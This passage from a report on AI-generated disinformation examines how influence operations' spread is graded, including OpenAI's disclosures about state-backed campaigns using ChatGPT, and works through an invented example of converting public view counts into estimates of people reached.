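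The study also moves from views to people without explanation. According to its summary, people saw the 112 items tens of millions of times, but a later passage says that the items reached "an audience of tens of millions of Internet users, if not more". The published counts support the number of views. Three items had about 11 million, 9 million and 6 million views, and another 19 had at least a million each, for a total of at least 45 million. But 45 million views would mean tens of millions of people only if people rarely saw the same item repeatedly and the items' audiences overlapped little. If viewers averaged three views each across all the items, 45 million views would represent 15 million people, some of them outside Britain. The researchers argue that their audience numbers are almost certainly too low, since platforms restrict data and nobody can track encrypted messages. The real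 audience may well be in the tens of millions, but the view counts alone don't establish it.

One fake in the dataset, a video of the Conservative MP George Freeman announcing that he was joining Reform UK, had only about 2,000 views. The media discussed it, and it came up at Prime Minister's Questions in the House of Commons on 3 December 2025. The Turkish protest picture had about 5,500 times as many views and no comparable consequence. Most people who learned of the Freeman video through the news presumably also learned that it was fake, so the coverage didn't multiply the number of people deceived.

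### Grading spread without counting people

Investigators of influence operations often avoid estimating audience size. Many instead use the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It grades an operation from 1 to 6 by how far its content has spread beyond the accounts that first posted it.

| Level | How far the content has spread | Grades that OpenAI has given |
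|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese posts about American technology policy, June 2026 |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several | The highest grade in an early report on five state-backed operations |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some pickup by authentic audiences | A Russian-run fake research institute, August 2026 (low end) |
| 4 | Beyond social media into the news media | Chinese articles planted in Latin American media |
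| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent figures repeat it | |
| 6 | A policy response, violence or other concrete action | |

Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* describes the early report. The June 2026 grade, Category One, comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which covers two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other produced cartoons attacking US tariffs. Suspect accounts posted the material on X, where most posts got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI did not estimate how many people saw it.

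For operations like these, the missing count matters little, because an audience of a few hundred and one of a few thousand would both be tiny. In other cases, the level can be a poor guide to the number of people reached. A post that gets 3 million views within one political community on X stays at level 1, while a paid article in a newspaper is graded level 4 even if hardly anyone reads it. OpenAI graded the Chinese articles in Latin America level 4 while stating that it could not independently determine how many people had engaged with them. The levels also only rank operations, so two at level 2 don't add up to one at level 4.

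Operators can fake the evidence for a grade, as they can fake views. OpenAI (2025) revisited an operation that it had placed at level 3 the year before. It had chosen that level largely because of the operation's apparent partnerships with British websites, which other researchers then showed were probably fictional. The operation's YouTube channel had a modest total of about 255,000 views across 50 videos, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos further or that the media had cited them.

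The scale can capture things that view counts miss, and the fake research institute, called the International Burke Institute, is an example. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, most of its posts had few views, but it had assembled a list of supposed expert affiliates and claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts promoting the institute. An organisation that looks credible might eventually place a story with a newspaper, so a low view count early on doesn't show how much harm it could do later.

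#### A school event in Peru

OpenAI's October 2026 report describes a case in which very few people needed to see the original fake. Russian operatives said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report about the event then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

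OpenAI called this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found because a political figure had responded in public. "Widest-reaching" refers to the chain of events, not the number of people. The deception began with a handful of school staff, and nobody has estimated how many Poles heard about it. The politician also only made a suggestion, which is well short of a law.

Much of the evidence for such cases comes from the operatives' own reports to their superiors, which they wrote with ChatGPT. OpenAI found that they sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused.

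The same October report covered an Iranian campaign that published nearly 100 articles under seven invented names. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the campaign's social media comments attracted few views, while one outlet that carried its articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The follower count is not a useful estimate of how many people read the articles, but it suggests looking for readers at the outlets that carried them. OpenAI found that operations aimed at established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. A search of X alone would have missed most of the audience for the operations aimed at established media.

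OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a single batch of AI-generated posts in which some got tens of thousands of views and others got almost none. The popularity of the posting account seemed to affect views more than the text did. Counting AI-generated items is therefore no better a guide to harm than counting views.

### Large harm from a small audience

The sum at the start of this section includes only harm to people who saw the content. Some of the worst harm falls on people who did not see it, and that harm may depend on whether one particular person saw the content.

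According to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, which held that a Washington restaurant was hiding a child sex ring, convinced hundreds of thousands of Americans in 2016. One of them went to the restaurant with a gun. If each believer had a 1 in 300,000 chance of committing such an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be about 10 percent with 30,000 believers and 63 percent with 300,000, and an attack would be nearly certain with 3 million. An experiment with a few thousand participants would almost never include a future attacker and would find no effect on violence.

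The number of distinct believers is the right measure for this kind of harm, and reach is a much better starting point for estimating it than views. If views by bots, or repeat views by the same devoted followers, make up nine-tenths of a fake's view count, a risk estimate based on views could be nearly ten times too high. The followers may still deserve attention, since repeated exposure could make a person more likely to act.

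A false claim can do more harm by reaching one powerful person than by reaching a large crowd. Around 2000, few South Africans had heard of the theory, published in an academic journal, that HIV did not cause AIDS. But President Thabo Mbeki had, and he changed the country's health policy. *Estimating the lost benefits of antiretroviral drug use in South Africa* (Chigwedere et al., 2008) attributed more than 330,000 deaths to the government's failure to provide treatment. The policy could have caused these deaths even if hardly any of the people who died had encountered the theory.

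AI-generated material has already misled officials, though with far smaller consequences. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* cites reports that an AI video about an invented coup in France led an African leader to contact President Emmanuel Macron in December 2025. It also cites the West Midlands police chief's apology in January 2026, after an AI error helped justify a ban affecting the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. One reader was enough for that error to have an effect, and no platform would have recorded an impression of it.

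A fake can also harm the person it depicts. After the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, an AI-generated image appeared to show a wounded survivor, Arsen Ostrovsky, smiling as a woman applied fake blood to his face. People responded with antisemitic abuse, threats and accusations that he had staged the attack. How much he suffered would depend on how many people threatened him, how seriously and for how long, so ten people who found his address would matter more than ten thousand who scrolled past the image. Whether he saw the image himself would matter little.

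Fraud victims see the material, but they are a tiny fraction of the audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* describes a network, probably based in Cambodia, that used social media advertisements and a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist to lure Indonesian men into paying for invented dating services. It was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, about $1,200, although the report converts it to $12,000. Knowing whether the advertisements had one million views or ten million would be almost no help in estimating the losses. Complaints to banks and the police are incomplete, because many victims are too embarrassed to report a romance scam, but each complaint at least identifies someone who lost money.

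## A worked estimate from view counts to people

Some harms depend on how many people saw a fake, and estimates of that number usually start from public view counts. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of more than two dozen channels posting synthetic political news. The nearly two billion views cover everything the channels posted, although they inserted invented events only occasionally. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, reported in April 2026 that AI-made videos of soldiers had drawn 29.6 million views across at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. Both sources correctly call their totals views. Converting either total into a number of people would require facts that public view counters don't show, such as where the viewers live and how often each of them watched.

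The example below and all its percentages are invented. An AI-made video appears on 1 March in a country with 50 million adults. Four weeks later, a researcher reads the public counters and finds 12 million views on platform A, 6 million on B and 2 million on C.

| Millions | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded views | 12.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Views inside the country (50%, 70%, 90%) | 6.0 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
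| After removing fake views (30%, 10%, none) | 4.2 | 3.78 | 1.8 | 9.78 |
| Divided by average frequency (1.8, 1.4, 1.2) | 2.33 | 2.70 | 1.50 | 6.53 |
| On A, divided by 1.1 accounts per person | 2.12 | 2.70 | 1.50 | 6.32 |

Only A needs the last step, because its frequency is an average per account. The frequencies for B and C come from a panel of people, so dividing by them gives the number of people directly.

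### Where the numbers would come from

**The domestic share.** The Media Rating Council requires measurement companies to exclude activity outside the area they report on, which removes 8 million views here, more than any other step. A researcher could ask people who reposted the video to share their statistics pages, where the platform offers a breakdown by country. Otherwise, the language of the comments gives a rough idea of where viewers are. Even the platforms estimate location. According to Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US financial regulator, the company uses signals such as IP addresses and what users disclose, and a user who connects through a proxy server may appear to be wherever the server is.

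Proxies also connect this step to the next one, because they affect where bots appear to be. The table applies A's 30 percent fake share to the domestic views, which is right only if bots and real viewers appear in the same places in the same proportions. Suppose instead that 30 percent of all 12 million views on A are fake, or 3.6 million. If the bots all appear to be abroad, the 6 million domestic views are all genuine, and A reached about 3.0 million people. If the bots all appear to be inside the country, only 2.4 million domestic views are genuine, and A reached 1.2 million people.

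**The fake share** also depends on the platform and on when someone reads the counter. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), the full account of the NATO StratCom COE test, reports that 43 percent of the engagement bought on X was still online after four weeks, compared with 56 percent on YouTube and 79 percent on Facebook. If an operator bought 3 million views, 1.3 million would still be showing at X's rate and 2.4 million at Facebook's. The percentages combine views with likes, comments and other engagement on non-political posts, so they are only a rough guide to views of a political fake.

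A low like count would not settle the matter either, since advertising can also produce many views and few likes. The same researchers spent €130 on ads run from purchased fake accounts and got 206,234 views and 200 likes, or about one like per thousand views.

**Average frequency** is the hardest figure to get from outside the platform. Someone who reposted the video may be able to see how many unique viewers that copy had. But the average frequency for one copy is too low for the whole video, because it misses repeat views by people who saw several copies.

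The correction for accounts is better supported. Meta matches accounts to people using device information, IP addresses and user names, then calibrates the result with surveys. It estimates that its margin of error is usually about 3 percent of its daily users worldwide, but says the true error could be larger. Outsiders can't do this matching, but a correction of 1.1 is already fairly large, since duplicate accounts in the earlier example inflated the count by only 2 to 12 percent.

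The invented case leaves out two stages on the IAB's list for measuring reach. Checking that the content was visible for long enough to count would lower the estimate, while adjusting for people watching on a shared screen would raise it. If one view in ten had a second viewer who wasn't counted elsewhere, reach would be up to a tenth higher.

### Combining the three platforms

The combined audience is between 2.7 million people (5 percent of the country's adults), the largest single audience, and 6.3 million (13 percent), the sum of all three. If the audiences overlap only by chance, the total is 6.1 million, close to the upper limit because each platform reached only 3 to 5 percent of adults.

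Shen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Independence Approximation to Cross-media Incremental Reach*, give an adjusted formula for two audiences that are related:

combined reach = *r*₁ + *r*₂ − *ρ* × *r*₁ × *r*₂

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are shares of the population, and *ρ* is 1 when the audiences overlap only by chance. For A and B, chance alone would give an overlap of about 115,000 people. With a *ρ* of 5, the overlap would be about 570,000, and if everyone who saw the video on A also saw it on B, *ρ* would be about 18.5. *ρ* cannot be estimated from view counts. If *ρ* were 3 for every pair of platforms, the three together would have reached roughly 5.6 million people.

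Researchers disagree about whether *ρ* is usually near 1. Shen and colleagues, who worked at Google, compared the chance assumption with direct counts from a Japanese panel that tracked television and YouTube advertising in May 2017. They applied the assumption within age and sex groups, and only to people who had both a television and an internet device. The errors were mostly small, and estimates were too high about as often as too low. Relative errors were larger where YouTube added few people. When it added less than 2 percent of the population, one estimate in twenty was off by more than half. The researchers had also filled in YouTube impressions that the panel missed, which they note made the two audiences look less related than they were.

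Morse and Joglegkar, in *Methods for Cross-Platform Reach that are 40% More Accurate than Random Duplication*, studied broadcast and cable television, streaming and online video in several markets and found the opposite: chance formulas systematically undercount overlap. Both studies concern advertising, which buyers spread across broad audiences. The audiences for a political fake on three social platforms probably overlap more, so 6.1 million is better treated as a high estimate than as a best guess.

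Comparing the estimates with real data can catch impossible results. Meta reports that the Facebook post with the most viewers in the United States in the first quarter of 2026 reached 39.4 million accounts, and the twentieth reached 23.6 million. If each account belonged to a different adult, those posts reached about 15 and 9 percent of the country's roughly 270 million adults. Treating A's 12 million views as people would mean that 24 percent of adults saw the video on one platform, well above the share for the top Facebook post. The estimates of 4 percent on A and 5 percent on B are much more plausible. The comparison is loose because Meta counts each post separately and leaves out advertisements, while a fake may circulate in hundreds of copies.

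### Which assumption matters most

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Millions of people | Lower limit | Chance overlap | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 2.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| A: 25% of views are domestic | 2.7 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| A: 75% of views are domestic | 3.2 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| A: no fake views | 3.0 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| A: 60% of views are fake | 2.7 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
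| A: average frequency of 1 per account | 3.8 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| A: average frequency of 5 per account | 2.7 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| A: 1.0 accounts per person | 2.7 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| A: 1.2 accounts per person | 2.7 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| B: average frequency of 3 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

Overlap affects the estimate most, since it alone accounts for the difference between 2.7 million and 6.3 million people. Frequency on A has the next largest effect, moving the upper limit by 3 million. A frequency of 5 is plausible on a platform that counts every loop of a short clip as a view. The number of accounts per person has little effect.

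The ranking depends on the values tried, and would differ for a researcher who knew the frequency on A to within a few percent. But the upper limit can't fall below 4.2 million whatever we assume about A, because B and C alone contribute that much. If the domestic shares are right, only the assumption about shared screens could raise the limit above 12 million.

A has twice as many views as B, but B sets the lower limit because more people saw the video there. If people on B had seen the video an average of 3 times instead of 1.4, B's audience would fall to 1.3 million and A's 2.1 million would become the lower limit.

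Surveying a random panel of 2,500 adults would improve the estimate more than any amount of work on the view counters. About 135 of them would have seen the video if the lower limit were right, and about 316 if the upper limit were right, an easy difference to detect. The panel would also measure frequency and overlap.

### Publishing the result

The careless version of the finding is "20 million people saw it". That would be 40 percent of the country's adults, and it is between three and seven times too high on the original assumptions. A version fit to publish would be longer:

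An estimated 2.7 to 6.3 million adults, or 5 to 13 percent of the country's 50 million (national census), had the AI-generated video on their screens at least once on platforms A, B or C between 1 and 28 March. The estimate starts from 20 million public views, counted on 28 March. It assumes that 40 percent of those views came from abroad, that bots produced 30 percent of the remaining views on A and 10 percent on B, and that the average viewer saw the video about twice on A, 1.4 times on B and 1.2 times on C. The low figure applies if everyone who saw the video on A or C also saw it on B, and the high figure if nobody saw it on more than one platform. The high figure would fall to 5.0 million if viewers on A saw the video five times on average, and rise to 8.4 million if they saw it once. The estimate leaves out private messages, other websites and television, and does not measure how many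 people believed the video.

A headline has no room for this, but "Fake video probably reached 3 to 6 million adults" is short enough and keeps the unit and the range. The published range covers only the uncertainty about overlap, so the text also gives results for other frequencies on A. Those frequencies are per viewer, not per account, so the figure for a single viewing is 8.4 million instead of the table's 8.0 million. Rounding the chance-overlap estimate from 6,065,000 to 6 million also helps, because it removes three digits that no measurement supports.

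### Questions for other people's figures

Most published audience claims don't show how they were calculated. These questions can help a reader decide how much to trust such a claim. Several of them follow the IAB's list of what to disclose with a reach figure.

1. Does the number count views, accounts, households or people? If it counts people, how did anyone get from accounts to people?
2. What content does it cover? A channel's total may include hundreds of videos with nothing false in them.
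3. Which population does it describe, and how did the source exclude viewers from elsewhere?
4. Which dates does it cover, and when did someone read the counters?
5. How long did the content have to be on screen to count as a view, and does a replay count again?
6. Who removed the fake views, and by what method?
7. What average frequency did the source use, and did it come from this content or from something else?
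8. If the figure combines several platforms or posts, did the source remove people who appear more than once, or just add the totals?
9. How far does the figure move when the least certain assumption changes?
10. Does the person quoting the figure gain from a large one?
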